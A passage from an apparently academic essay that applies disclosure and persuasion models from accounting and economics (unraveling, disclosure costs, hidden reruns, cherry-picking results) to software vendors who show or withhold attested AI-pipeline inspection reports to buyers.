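Accounting researchers studied this doubt in the 1980s, with company managers as senders and investors as receivers. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. In his model, a manager may have no information and, if so, cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988) studied the same problem in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether a manager has no information or is withholding bad news,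 so managers can hide some of the bad news.

### The cut-off

Let p be the probability that the vendor holds one attested score, with all scores from 0 to 1 equally likely. Otherwise it has no report and cannot prove it has none, and its component has unmeasured quality, which averages 1/2 on the same scale. Showing a report is free. The buyer knows p but not whether this vendor has a report, and it pays a price equal to the score it expects.

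The argument starts as it did with the five scores. If every vendor stayed silent, the buyer would pay 0.5, so vendors with scores above 0.5 would show them. With p = 0.9, the remaining silent vendors are those without a report, who are worth 0.5 on average, and those with scores below 0.5, who are worth 0.25 on average. The buyer now pays them 0.295. Vendors with scores between 0.295 and 0.5 then show their reports too, and the price falls again:

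| What silence is worth | p = 1 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone silent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one round | 0.25 | 0.295 |
| After two rounds | 0.125 | 0.244 |
| After three rounds | 0.063 | 0.240 |
| In the end | 0 | 0.240 |

With p = 1, the price halves each round and goes to zero. With p = 0.9, it stops falling at 0.24, because the vendors without a report stay in the silent group and keep its average up.

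The stopping point has a formula. Call the cut-off x*. A vendor with exactly this score is indifferent between showing it and staying silent, so silence must also be worth x*. The silent group contains vendors without a report, with weight 1 − p and average 1/2, and vendors with scores below x*, with weight p x* and average x*/2. So

x* = [(1 − p)/2 + p x*²/2] / [(1 − p) + p x*]

Multiplying out gives p x*² + 2(1 − p)x* − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

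x* = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The total weight of the silent group, (1 − p) + p x*, then simplifies to √(1 − p).

| Chance that the vendor holds a report | Cut-off | Vendors that stay silent | Silent vendors that are hiding a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 3% | 97% |

Disclosure becomes complete only as p approaches 1. If every vendor with a report showed it, only vendors without one would be silent, and the buyer would pay 0.5 for silence. A vendor with a report of 0.1 would then hide it. This holds however small the group without reports is. Because the disclosure threshold depends on the square root of 1 − p, a small share of vendors without reports leads a much larger share to hide theirs. When one vendor in a hundred has no report, nine in a hundred hide theirs.

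Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, proves that any continuous distribution of scores has exactly one equilibrium cut-off, and that it lies below the average score. He also cites Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer's result that the equilibrium gives silence the lowest value possible under any disclosure policy. With p = 0.9, a cut-off of 0.1 would make silence worth 0.29 and a cut-off of 0.5 would make it worth 0.295, both above the equilibrium value of 0.24. So the buyer is still as skeptical as it can reasonably be, even though some silent vendors have no report.

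Vendors without a report subsidize those hiding one. With p = 0.9, both groups are paid 0.24 per component, but the components are worth 0.5 on average in the first group and 0.12 in the second. The buyer pays the right price on average.

### The vendor that has only silence

Full disclosure needs an evidence base, and there is none here because a vendor without a report can only stay silent. Every vendor with a score below 0.5 can stay silent too, and would like the buyer to believe it has no report.

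In the five-score example, the vendor with a 1 therefore hides its report whenever p is below 1. With p = 0.9, silence is worth about 1.7, so only the vendor with a 1 hides. With p = 0.5, silence is worth about 2.6, so the vendor with a 2 hides as well. If vendors could prove that they had no report, the buyer could again treat any other silent vendor with full skepticism, and vendors with reports would disclose all five scores.

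*Random Disclosure Costs* shows that full disclosure can return if vendors can publicly burn money. Suppose a vendor without a report burns 0.5, and the buyer pays 0.5 to any vendor that does so and nothing to one that neither burns the money nor shows a report. A vendor with a score of 0.1 gets 0.1 by showing its report and would net 0 by burning 0.5, so it shows the report. This is an equilibrium, but the vendor without a report ends up with nothing, when ordinary silence would have brought it 0.24. The paper expresses doubt that senders would settle on such an outcome.

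### A buyer who would say yes anyway

In the example with a prior of 0.3, doubt about whether a report exists does not help a vendor with a failing report, since the buyer rejects silent vendors anyway. Doubt matters when the buyer would adopt without a report.

Suppose 70 per cent of components are sound, the pipeline makes no mistakes, and half of 1,000 vendors have run it. Of the 500 inspected components, 350 pass and 150 fail. The 150 vendors whose components failed stay silent, as do the 500 without a report, 350 of whom have sound components. So 54 per cent of the 650 silent vendors have sound components, and the buyer adopts from all of them. It therefore adopts all 1,000 components, 300 of them flawed, as it would have if nobody had inspected anything.

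The buyer rejects silent vendors only when p is above 4/7. At p = 0.9, it decides correctly 93 per cent of the time. Its mistakes are now its rejections of the 70 vendors in 1,000 that have a sound component but no report.

### When showing a report is costly

A vendor may also withhold a report that the buyer knows it has, because producing the proof is costly or because showing the report would reveal something useful to competitors. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) introduced such disclosure costs.

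Suppose p = 1 and showing the report costs c. A vendor at the cut-off T gets T − c if it shows its score. If it stays silent, it gets the average of the scores below T, which is T/2. These are equal when T = 2c, so vendors with scores below 2c stay silent and receive c. With c = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.2 and silent vendors receive 0.1. Once c reaches 1/2, nobody shows a report.

The cost of the proof is probably too small to matter for most software. If a perfect component sells for 10,000 dollars, Solberg's 6.4 cents per proof makes c about 0.000006. Revealing secrets could cost far more, but that cost can shrink. Zhu notes in slides on Verrecchia's paper that the cut-off falls as the cost does, which could explain why some companies report late. A vendor might likewise release a middling report once it has patched the weakness it describes.

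Disclosure does not change the average price, so vendors as a group lose what they spend on it, an average of 0.08 each when c = 0.1. Smith points out that the firm would prefer to commit never to disclose. Jovanovic concludes that the market produces more disclosure than is best for society, and that a government should subsidize sales without disclosure. But he warns that his results seem to depend on special features of the model, in particular that nobody can misrepresent quality. Attestation makes that assumption more realistic, but the conclusion still does not carry over so easily. In the price example, the buyer's information changes only who pays what, whereas a report that helps a buyer avoid installing flawed software has a real benefit.

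### Doubt and cost together

*Random Disclosure Costs* combines both obstacles into a single disclosure cost that only the sender knows. This cost may be zero, moderate or infinite, and an infinite cost is equivalent to having no report. The sender discloses if its score minus its cost is at least the price it would get by staying silent.

The paper also gives an equation for the case where a report exists with probability p and costs c to show. With scores between 0 and 1, the equation becomes a quadratic with the solution

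T = [pc − (1 − p) + √((1 − p) + p²c²)] / p

| Chance that the vendor holds a report | Cut-off if showing is free | Cut-off if showing costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

The two obstacles have a larger effect together than either has alone. At p = 0.9, doubt alone gives 0.24, cost alone gives 0.20, and both together give 0.35, which is less than the sum of the separate effects.

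The condition for full disclosure, that the cost never exceeds the score, fails for any p below 1, because a vendor without a report has an infinite cost. A fixed cost c also violates the condition for vendors with scores below c. But some costs still allow full disclosure. Suppose an online marketplace takes 20 per cent of the price from a vendor that shows a report and nothing from a silent one. The cost is then a fifth of the score, so the condition holds. If all vendors below some score T are silent, they get T/2, while the vendor at T can get 0.8T by showing its report. This is true for every T above zero, so every vendor discloses. If the commission were more than 50 per cent, there would be another equilibrium in which everyone stays silent.

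Full disclosure can survive a fixed cost of showing a report if very bad outcomes are common enough. The paper's example is a distribution with no lower limit, in which the values below any negative threshold are on average exactly 1 worse than the threshold. If showing a report costs less than 1, a vendor at any such threshold does better to pay the cost than to withhold the report and have the buyer assume that average. A score from 0 to 1 cannot be distributed this way, but a component's value to its buyer might be, since a security breach can cost far more than the software did.

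These models predict that no report below the cut-off ever appears, but real companies often publish bad news. *Random Disclosure Costs* estimates its model on 19,060 yearly observations of company earnings forecasts and finds an average disclosure cost of 1.8 standard deviations of earnings surprises, with a spread of 4.0. If costs follow a normal distribution, as the estimate assumes, about a third are negative. Companies with negative costs gain something from disclosure apart from the share price, such as a lower risk of lawsuits. This is an inference from a fitted model, since nobody observes the costs directly. Still, it suggests that a buyer who sees some poor inspection reports should not conclude that vendors are showing all of them.

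### Which pipeline would the vendor choose?

The vendor may also choose what kind of report the pipeline produces. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, studies a sender who picks a test knowing that it will yield provable results only with some probability, which he calls the test's reliability. For example, the results may not arrive by the receiver's deadline. A sender who gets a result can show it or pretend to have none. Each receiver accepts if the expected quality meets its own standard, and few receivers have very low or very high standards.

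If reliability is below a certain level, the sender chooses a pass/fail test. Above that level, the sender chooses a test that reports "fail" for the lowest qualities, "pass" for the highest, and the exact quality for those in between.

In one of his illustrations, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers' standards also lie between 0 and 1, most often near 0.6. Take a vendor with p = 0.5. Without inspection, buyers expect a quality of 0.5, and 41.7 per cent of them adopt. If the pipeline gives exact scores, vendors hide everything below 0.41 and an average of 41.6 per cent adopt, so inspection gains the vendor nothing. If the pipeline reports only pass or fail, and passes everything above 0.34, 43.4 per cent adopt. Vendors would have hidden exact scores between 0.34 and 0.41, but they show a pass. The coarser test helps a vendor that cannot promise to show bad results, because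 it produces fewer of them.

At p = 0.9, the best pipeline reports "fail" for scores below 0.24, the exact score from 0.24 to 0.35, and "pass" above 0.35. With this pipeline, 47.5 per cent of buyers adopt. At p = 1, adoption rises to 50.2 per cent, the commitment payoff, so a vendor benefits if buyers know that it always has a report. In a 2019 draft, Shishkin shows that buyers also gain from a higher p.

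These figures assume that buyers see which pipeline the vendor chose even if the vendor shows them nothing. With attestation alone, a silent vendor's choice stays secret. Shishkin finds that low reliability still leads to a pass/fail test then, but with a higher threshold (0.38 at p = 0.5). This threshold falls as reliability (p) rises, whereas it rises with p when buyers see the choice.

Vendors may therefore choose a simple pass badge while inspections are rare, even though exact scores would cost no more to attest. Buyers who care only about expected quality would prefer exact scores even at a low p, because Shishkin's analysis implies that a more detailed test always leaves them better informed, after allowing for what the vendor hides.

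### How likely is it that an AI report exists?

Smith sorts real cases by whether the information clearly exists. Companies that black out parts of their contracts know what the contracts say, so they must be withholding those parts because of the cost of disclosure. Investors don't know when a company will get the results of a drug trial, so they cannot tell whether a quiet company has them. He finds earnings forecasts harder to place, because it is hard to see how a firm could have no useful information about its own earnings.

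Attested inspections are probably moving from the second kind of case towards the third. When proofs are this quick and cheap, "we had no time to run it" is a weak excuse. A vendor that advertises that it runs the pipeline automatically on every release has a p close to 1, and buyers should treat its silence as a bad sign. They should value a silent vendor at 0.09 if p = 0.99, compared with 0.41 if p = 0.5.

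A vendor with a poor score therefore benefits from a believable reason for not using the pipeline. It might say that it has a policy against giving its source code to AI systems, or that the certified version does not support its programming language. Such reasons are often true, so they are also believable when a vendor gives them to hide a poor score.

Vendors may also decide whether to run the pipeline based on what they expect it to find. If the chance of having a report equals the component's quality, a component worth 0.8 has a report 80 per cent of the time. Half of all components then have a report, but those without one are worth only 1/3 on average. The cut-off drops from 0.41 to 0.32, because the lack of a report is now a bad sign in itself.

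A legal duty to run the pipeline raises p, but if only 90 per cent of vendors comply, those with scores below 0.24 can still withhold their reports and pass as non-compliers. A fine for having no report makes this expensive, since the vendor has to admit to breaking the law. In the formula above, the fine is a negative cost of showing. With 90 per cent compliance, a fine of 0.25 lowers the cut-off to 0.07, and a fine of 0.5 brings full disclosure. The fine has to fall on anyone who cannot produce a report, including vendors who never ran the pipeline. Whether a duty to hand over the reports would work better is a separate matter.

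Sometimes a vendor later reveals that it withheld a report. Jung and Kwon observe that if investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared, the managers must have been withholding that information. Suppose a vendor hides a score of 0.2, and a researcher then publishes a flaw that leads buyers to expect 0.1. The vendor now gains by showing its report. If the attestation carries a date or nonce from before the news, buyers will see that the vendor already had the report.

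A buyer can raise p most directly by ordering the inspection itself. The vendor then needs an excuse, such as a crash, to withhold the result. If one run in a hundred really crashes and the buyer cannot check, vendors with scores below 0.09 will also report a crash. About ten vendors in a hundred will then report one, nine of them falsely. A buyer with many vendors could notice that reported crashes are ten times too common, but could not tell which ones are false. The buyer should be careful about offering a second attempt, because a vendor could falsely claim a crash to get another run and a chance at a better score.

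## Running the pipeline again in secret and showing the best result

A vendor can get a second run by falsely reporting a crash. Unless something limits its runs, it can also make hidden runs of the pipeline, which the buyer cannot detect.

A vendor can easily hide extra runs of an AI pipeline. Each run costs cents and takes a minute or two, while a second human inspection can cost as much as the first. Sampling can change the verdict from one run to the next, and the attestation does not show how many runs came before. A human inspector hired five times would remember the earlier visits, but the pipeline keeps nothing from earlier runs.

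### How many hidden runs a pass can survive

Take again the pipeline that passes 90 per cent of sound components and 10 per cent of flawed ones, when 30 per cent of all components are sound. The vendor runs it n times and shows a pass if it has one. All n runs fail with probability 0.1ⁿ for a sound component and 0.9ⁿ for a flawed one, so a buyer who sees a pass and knows n believes that the component is sound with probability

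0.3 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ) / [0.3 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)]

| Runs | Flawed components with at least one pass | Belief after a pass | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 47% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.40 | 0 |

The buyer adopts at a belief of 1/2 or more, so a pass no longer persuades it once it expects six runs. Up to five, the vendor gains from each additional run the buyer expects, because more flawed components pass, so it would like the buyer to believe that it stops at five. But if the buyer believed that, a vendor with five fails would run the pipeline a sixth time, since another run is nearly free and a pass would make the sale. The buyer can therefore count on the vendor stopping at five only if something prevents a sixth run.

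If the buyer does not know how many times each vendor ran the pipeline, the value of a pass depends on the average pass rate of flawed components across vendors. Suppose half of all vendors run the pipeline once and half run it ten times. Then 38 per cent of flawed components get a pass, and the probability that a component with a pass is sound is only 0.52. This hurts the vendors that run the pipeline once, because the probability for their components would be 0.79 if the buyer knew they had run it only once.

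The table also assumes that each run is an independent draw, but some errors repeat. If the model does not recognize a certain kind of flaw, it will miss it every time. In the extreme case, where a component always gets the same verdict, a pass is worth 0.79 after any number of runs. If half of the pipeline's errors repeat and half are random, a pass loses its value at the ninth run instead of the sixth. A buyer therefore needs to know how often the pipeline gives different verdicts on the same component, as well as its overall error rate.

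### A stricter pipeline

The buyer's doubt about hidden runs can also be built into the test. The 3/7 test leaves the buyer at exactly 1/2, so any suspicion of a second run makes it worthless. If the buyer expects two runs, the vendor needs a test that passes a flawed component at least once in two tries with probability 3/7. Writing q for the pass rate of flawed components in a single run, this means

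1 − (1 − q)² = 3/7, so q ≈ 0.24

If the buyer took a single pass from this test at face value, their belief would be 0.64. Allowing for two runs lowers it to 1/2, and the chance of adoption is 0.6, as with commitment. To keep this result, q has to be about 0.054 with ten expected runs and about 0.0056 with a hundred.

Arieli and Stewart show that this remedy also works when the buyer does not know the number of runs. In their example, a sender can always run one experiment, and after each one it has a fixed probability of being able to run another. It repeats the same experiment as often as it can and shows the best result. In the vendor's case, if that probability is 1/2, for an average of two runs, the test may pass 3/11 (about 0.27) of flawed components. They prove that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action can always find an experiment whose best result over all repetitions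 gives the receiver the same beliefs as the committed optimum.

The buyer has to be able to see how strict the test was. In *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification* (Felgenhauer 2017), the receiver can pay to check the design of the experiment behind a result. The sender can persuade the receiver when experimenting in private, but communication breaks down when experiments are public and nothing restricts their design. An attestation makes part of this check easy because it names the pipeline, but the buyer still has to find out the error rate.

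A stricter pipeline must also be available to the vendor. A certified pipeline's error rates are fixed, and a stricter inspection usually fails more sound components. Hidden runs partly make up for this, because a sound component that fails once can pass on a later run.

### Asking for several passes

A buyer who cannot change the pipeline can ask for more than one pass. If the vendor secretly runs the pipeline ten times with the original error rates, almost every sound component will pass at least four times.

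| Passes that the buyer requires | Flawed components that reach this number | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.97 |

Three passes selected from ten runs are stronger evidence than one pass from a single honest run, but only if the vendor is limited to ten runs. A vendor with no limit will eventually collect any number of passes for any component.

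Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, model an agent who wants a yes from a decision maker. Both initially think the two states equally likely. The agent can repeat one imperfect test as often as it likes and hide any result, limited only by a cost c per run. A yes is worth U to the agent in either state. The decision maker says yes if the agent shows enough favorable results, and Felgenhauer and Schulte call the required number the standard of evidence.

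The evidence is informative only because the agent sometimes gives up. After each fail, the agent becomes more pessimistic about the state and so about its chance of further passes. It gives up when another run is no longer worth its cost, which happens more often when the state is bad. So when the agent does not give up, the decision maker learns something about the state.

How much it learns depends on the ratio U/c. For a test that is right seven times in eight and a standard of one pass, their model gives:

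| Value of a yes, in units of the cost of a run | When the agent gives up | Belief after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4.6 | After one fail | 0.88 |
| 4.6 to 7.1 | After two fails | 0.81 |
| 7.1 to 7.9 | After three fails | 0.75 |
| 8 or more | Never | 0.5 |

In the last row, the agent would keep rerunning the pipeline even if it were certain that the state was bad, so a pass provides no information. The decision maker can respond by raising the standard. In the second row, requiring two passes instead of one raises the decision maker's belief that the state is good from 0.81 to 0.95 and lowers the chance of approval from 0.61 to 0.46. If runs are free, no standard works. The same evidence is also less persuasive when it comes from a party with more at stake, and Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that this is why a small environmental group may be more persuasive than a large firm with identical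 findings.

These results imply that when each run costs little, the buyer must require many passes to deter secret reruns. An agent that knows the state is bad expects to need n/(1 − p) runs to collect n passes, where p is the test's accuracy, so it gives up only if n is above (1 − p)U/c. Suppose the sale is worth 10,000 dollars to the vendor, the pipeline is right 90 per cent of the time and a run costs 6.4 cents, Solberg's price for one proof. The buyer would then have to require more than 15,625 passes to make a vendor with a bad component give up. A vendor with a sound component would spend about 1,100 dollars to collect them. Checking them at 19 seconds each would take the buyer more than three days on one processor core.

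Most buyers would set a limit long before that. Felgenhauer and Schulte show that if the decision maker can take in at most N results, persuasion is impossible once a run costs (1 − p)U/N or less. For a buyer who reads up to ten reports, a run would have to cost more than 100 dollars for persuasion to be possible. They mention that restricting the kinds of evidence that count can help, because it makes favorable evidence harder to find. They see this as one reason scientific journals distrust new methods, which give a researcher more ways to search for a publishable result. A buyer has the same reason to accept only one pipeline with one prompt.

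Cheap runs do no harm if the agent doesn't care which conclusion the evidence supports. In an extension of the model, a researcher can publish either a finding or its opposite, as long as the evidence is strong enough. The researcher collects results until there are enough to publish one side, and that side is more likely to be the true one, so low costs simply encourage research. This applies to a security analyst who earns a reputation by showing convincingly that a component is sound or that it is flawed, but not to the vendor selling it.

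### Looking before asking for an attestation

The estimate of 1,100 dollars is based on the vendor paying for a proof of every run. But the vendor can avoid this by previewing, which means running the same pipeline without an attestation, reading the report, and asking for a proof only if the result is good.

Solberg's proofs take over 40 times as long as the computation, so an unproved run costs about 0.14 cents. A vendor with a flawed component needs ten runs on average for each pass, which costs 7.8 cents including the proof of the passing run, while a vendor with a sound component pays 6.6 cents. Because these costs now hardly differ, they do much less to separate the vendors. The buyer would need to require about 128,000 passes to make a vendor with a flawed component give up, and a vendor with a sound component would spend about 8,400 dollars of its 10,000-dollar sale on them.

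Previewing also gets around a limit on attested runs, because a vendor allowed only one can do all its searching for a good result beforehand. Whether that helps depends on where the randomness comes from.

| Who sets the random number | What a preview tells the vendor | Belief after a pass, with one attested run |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The exact result for each number it tries | 0.30 |
| Nobody, because the pipeline always uses the same one | The exact result | 0.79, or 0.30 if the vendor can edit the input |
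| The chip, afresh for each run | Only the chance of a pass | 0.79 |
| The buyer, once the vendor has fixed the input | Only the chance of a pass | 0.79 |

A fixed number rules out a lucky second draw on the same component, and a buyer who expects a report will treat a refusal to show one as a fail. But the vendor can rename a few variables or reword a comment and preview the result again. Each such edit may give a new draw, so a vendor with a flawed component can search for a version that happens to pass.

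A number that the buyer supplies avoids this weakness if it arrives after the vendor has published a fingerprint of the component. The vendor may still compute the result, see a fail and refuse to hand it over. But the buyer knows how many numbers it has sent, so it knows how many draws the vendor has had. If the vendor claims a crash and asks for another number, the buyer should be wary of a pass on the second attempt. A sound component fails and then passes with probability 0.1 × 0.9, and a flawed one does so with the same probability, 0.9 × 0.1. If every crash is a hidden fail, the pass is therefore no evidence of soundness, and the buyer's belief that the component is sound stays at 0.3. If one run in a hundred really crashes, the belief rises to 0.32.

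This protection does not extend across buyers. If a vendor with a flawed component takes one number from each of ten buyers, it will convince one of them on average. Each buyer's belief of 0.79 after a pass is still correct, because the vendor did not select that buyer's report from several.

### When hidden testing leaves the buyer better informed

Hidden runs do not always hurt the buyer. *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Loerke, 2017) lets the sender design each test after seeing the earlier results. In equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both sides, private testing makes persuasion less likely than public testing does and gives the receiver better information.

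In the equilibria Herresthal (2020) describes in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, the sender runs a single test whether testing is public or private. When testing is private, the sender chooses a more informative test so that the receiver can believe the sender would not test again after a bad result.

As a rough illustration from the vendor's case, suppose a test passes every sound component and a share q of flawed ones, and each run costs a tenth of what a sale is worth. A fail tells the vendor that its component is flawed, and running the test again is worth the cost only if q is above 0.1. If the buyer accepts only tests with q of 0.1 or less, the vendor stops after one fail, and the buyer can treat a pass as the result of a single run. The chance of adoption is then 0.37 instead of 0.6, and the buyer is right 93 per cent of the time instead of 70. If a run costs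 a hundredth of a sale, q can be at most 0.01, and the buyer is right over 99 per cent of the time. This agrees with another result of Felgenhauer and Loerke, that decisions improve as the sender's stakes rise. With the fixed test of Felgenhauer and Schulte, higher stakes make each pass worth less, because the sender cannot choose a stricter test to reassure the receiver. At 6.4 cents a run and 10,000 dollars a sale, the pipeline could pass only about six in a million flawed components, which is far stricter than any inspection of real software.

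Herresthal studies a fixed test with a limited number of runs and no cost per run. In one of her examples, two runs are possible and the sender always wants approval. The 90 per cent pipeline behaves the same way if the buyer is cautious and adopts only at a belief of at least 0.75. When the buyer can see every run, the vendor stops after one pass, because that raises the belief to 0.79 and a failed second run would lose the adoption. When runs are hidden, the vendor makes both, and one reported pass raises the belief only to 0.69. The buyer therefore insists on two passes. Out of 1,000 components, it now adopts 7 flawed ones instead of 70, but rejects 57 sound ones instead of 30. This is a clear gain for a buyer who minds a wrong adoption three times as much as a wrong rejection, as a threshold of 0.75 implies. The vendor loses, because adoption falls from 34 per cent to 25.

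Her main result is that both sides can gain, but only if the sender also wants to avoid approval when the product is almost certainly bad, perhaps because of lawsuits. Suppose 70 per cent of components are sound, the pipeline is right 75 per cent of the time, and the vendor can run it three times. The buyer adopts a component if the chance that it is sound is at least 1/2, so it would adopt without any inspection. The vendor would rather withdraw a component if that chance is below 10 per cent, which happens only after three fails.

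If the buyer can see the runs, the vendor does not run the pipeline at all. Two fails would lead the buyer to reject a component the vendor still wanted to sell, and this risk outweighs what the vendor would gain from learning that a component fails three times. The buyer adopts everything and is right 70 per cent of the time. If the runs are hidden, the vendor avoids this risk. It runs the pipeline three times, shows a pass if it has one and withdraws the component otherwise. Out of 1,000 components, it withdraws about 138, of which 127 are flawed. The buyer is now right 82 per cent of the time, and the vendor is slightly better off too.

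This result holds only for an intermediate conflict of interest. A vendor that always wants the sale would never withdraw anything, and one that agrees with the buyer about when to sell would test openly. The result also holds only if the buyer was already ready to adopt, so it does not help a vendor whose components are 30 per cent likely to be sound.

### Hiding only the later runs

Lou's preliminary paper *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) considers a sender who can show a result only by also showing every earlier one. The sender can still hide later results, like a company that publishes its accounts up to some date.

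This rule would largely solve the vendor's problem with a fixed pipeline. With the 3/7 test, a fail proves that the component is flawed, so a later pass shown alongside it is useless. With the 90 per cent pipeline, a fail and a pass cancel out, and the buyer's belief depends only on how many more passes than fails it sees. The vendor keeps running until it is one pass ahead, then stops and shows the whole series. A sound component gets there sooner or later, but a flawed one has only a one-in-nine chance of ever doing so, however long the vendor continues. The belief after such a series is

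0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/9) ≈ 0.79

That is the same as after a single honest run, even though the number of runs is unlimited and the buyer does not see those that came later. The chance of adoption is 0.38, slightly higher than with one run. The rule works only if the buyer can tell which run was the first, and an attestation does not contain that information. (Logs and registers, discussed later, are attempts to supply it.)

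Lou's sender still does worse than he would with commitment when the receiver has more than two options. In Lou's example, a professor shows a dean evidence of good research to get a raise. The dean initially puts the probability that the research is good at 0.2. The dean gives a small raise, worth 1 to the professor, if that probability reaches 0.4, and a big one, worth 1.2, if it reaches 0.8. With commitment, the professor would choose a test that takes the dean to 0.4 half of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But a good result would tempt him to run a perfect test in secret, as it did the vendor whose buyer had three options, so the dean would refuse the small raise. The professor's best choice is then a much stricter test that takes the dean to 0.8 a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.3.

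### A sender who designs every test

Dai and colleagues study the same temptation without Lou's rule, in the game already described, where private experiments follow a public one. The sender's capacity is the largest number of private experiments it can run. It runs them one at a time and can base each design on earlier results, and every result it shows comes with its design. The receiver knows how likely each capacity is, but not the sender's actual capacity or how many private experiments it ran.

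A belief is credible, in their terms, if the sender could not gain by proving any of the states that the belief leaves open. The vendor in the earlier example earns 0, 2 or 3 from rejection, small-scale use or full adoption, with thresholds at 1/3 and 2/3. A belief of 0 is credible because it leaves open only the state in which the component is flawed, and the vendor gains nothing by proving that. Beliefs of 2/3 or more are credible because the vendor already gets 3. Every belief in between is non-credible, since a vendor with a sound component would gain by proving it sound.

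The capacity for extra runs causes no trouble if the receiver knows how large it is. Suppose a chip allows exactly three attested runs after the public one, and the buyer knows this. The vendor can use all three on an empty file, which reveals nothing, and show the three reports. The buyer then knows that no result is hidden. Dai and colleagues prove that when capacity is known, the sender gets its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, because it can always use up its capacity in this way.

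Unknown capacity matters only in some games. Their first theorem covers games where the sender always prefers higher actions and the receiver wants to take higher actions in better states. If the best committed experiment leads only to credible beliefs, the sender can get its commitment payoff in some equilibrium, whatever the receiver thinks about capacity. The vendor whose buyer can only adopt or reject can do this, because its best experiment leads only to the beliefs 0 and 1/2, which are both credible. If the best experiment leads to even one non-credible belief, then for some distributions of capacity the sender falls short of its commitment payoff by at least a fixed amount in every equilibrium.

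The second theorem drops the assumption about preferences but needs a stronger temptation. In some state, the sender must prefer proving that state to every belief that the best experiment could produce there. The vendor meets this condition with a prior of 0.3. If its component is sound, the best test always moves the buyer's belief to 1/3, which is worth 2 to the vendor, while a proof would be worth 3. With a prior of 0.5 the condition fails, because the best test moves the buyer's belief to 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, and at 2/3 the vendor gains nothing from a proof.

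Where the condition holds, the sender falls short in every equilibrium if enough different capacities are each reasonably likely. If it did not, the earlier copying argument implies that each additional run would have to be worth at least a fixed amount to the vendor (0.3 when the prior is 0.3). With twelve possible capacities, the vendor with the most runs would then have to earn at least 3.3 more than the vendor with the fewest, but no vendor can earn more than 3.

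The third theorem shows that if the receiver is almost sure of the capacity, the sender can come close to its commitment payoff in some equilibrium. The shortfall is at most proportional to the probability of the other capacities.

Dai and colleagues also calculate the shortfall for a vendor like this one that can run at most one more test. At a prior of 0.3, commitment is worth 1.8 and a public perfect test is worth 0.9.

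| Chance that the vendor has no further run | Vendor's payoff in its best equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.71 |
| 1/3 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 1.80 |

The vendor does best when the buyer is certain whether the vendor can run the pipeline once more. At worst, when the buyer is unsure, the vendor loses a third of what commitment would add to full disclosure. With different thresholds and payoffs, it can lose almost all of that gain.

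Doubt about capacity does not always lead to a loss, even with non-credible beliefs. In another example, the sender first runs a useless public experiment. If it can then run another, it uses a lenient test and shows only a good result. A receiver who sees no second result doesn't know whether the sender couldn't run another experiment or is hiding a bad result. Averaging over the two cases happens to give exactly the lower belief that the best committed experiment would have produced.

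All these payoffs are the sender's best case. If the receiver thinks that any capacity, however large, is possible, there is always another equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything at the start and, in the vendor's example, earns only 0.9. Dai and colleagues find that the usual ways of choosing between equilibria do not settle which one to expect.

Dai and colleagues' negative results seem to contradict Arieli and Stewart, who find that a sender with at least one run can always reach the commitment payoff when the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action. The two papers differ on what the receiver may believe after a surprise. Under Arieli and Stewart's weaker equilibrium concept, a buyer who unexpectedly receives a proof that the component is sound can still doubt it, so the vendor gains nothing by running a perfect test in secret. Dai and colleagues require the buyer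 to assign zero probability to any state that the evidence rules out, which is more sensible for a valid attested proof.

### What changes when the pipeline is fixed

Dai and colleagues' negative results depend on a sender who can always run a perfect test. A vendor that can only rerun a certified pipeline has no such test, because a pipeline that errs 10 per cent of the time can never prove that a component is sound. The vendor still has a reason to seek a second pass, which would raise the buyer's belief that the component is sound from 0.79 to 0.97. But because a pass is not proof, the buyer can doubt an unexpected extra one.

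Their positive results don't apply here either. When the buyer can only adopt or reject, their sender keeps its 0.6 because both sides see the first result. Without a public first experiment, the theorem still holds as long as the sender has at least one run, because the sender can choose a test strict enough to allow for hidden runs. A vendor with a fixed 3/7 pipeline and a private first run can't choose a stricter test, and the buyer doesn't see its first result, so its passes are worthless as soon as the buyer suspects a second run.

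Real vendors fall between the two. Even if the certified model is fixed, a vendor partly designs its own test when it writes the prompt, chooses which files to submit or picks among several certified pipelines. If the attestation covers these choices, the buyer can see how lenient the test behind each pass was, but not how many other tests the vendor tried.

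## Do people and AI agents treat silence as bad news?

Unraveling happens only if the buyer treats a missing report as a bad one. Researchers have tested this premise on people for decades and have now run similar games with language models.

### What people do in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which a sender could show private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders showed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. The experimenters also asked both sides what they believed, which helps locate where unraveling breaks down.

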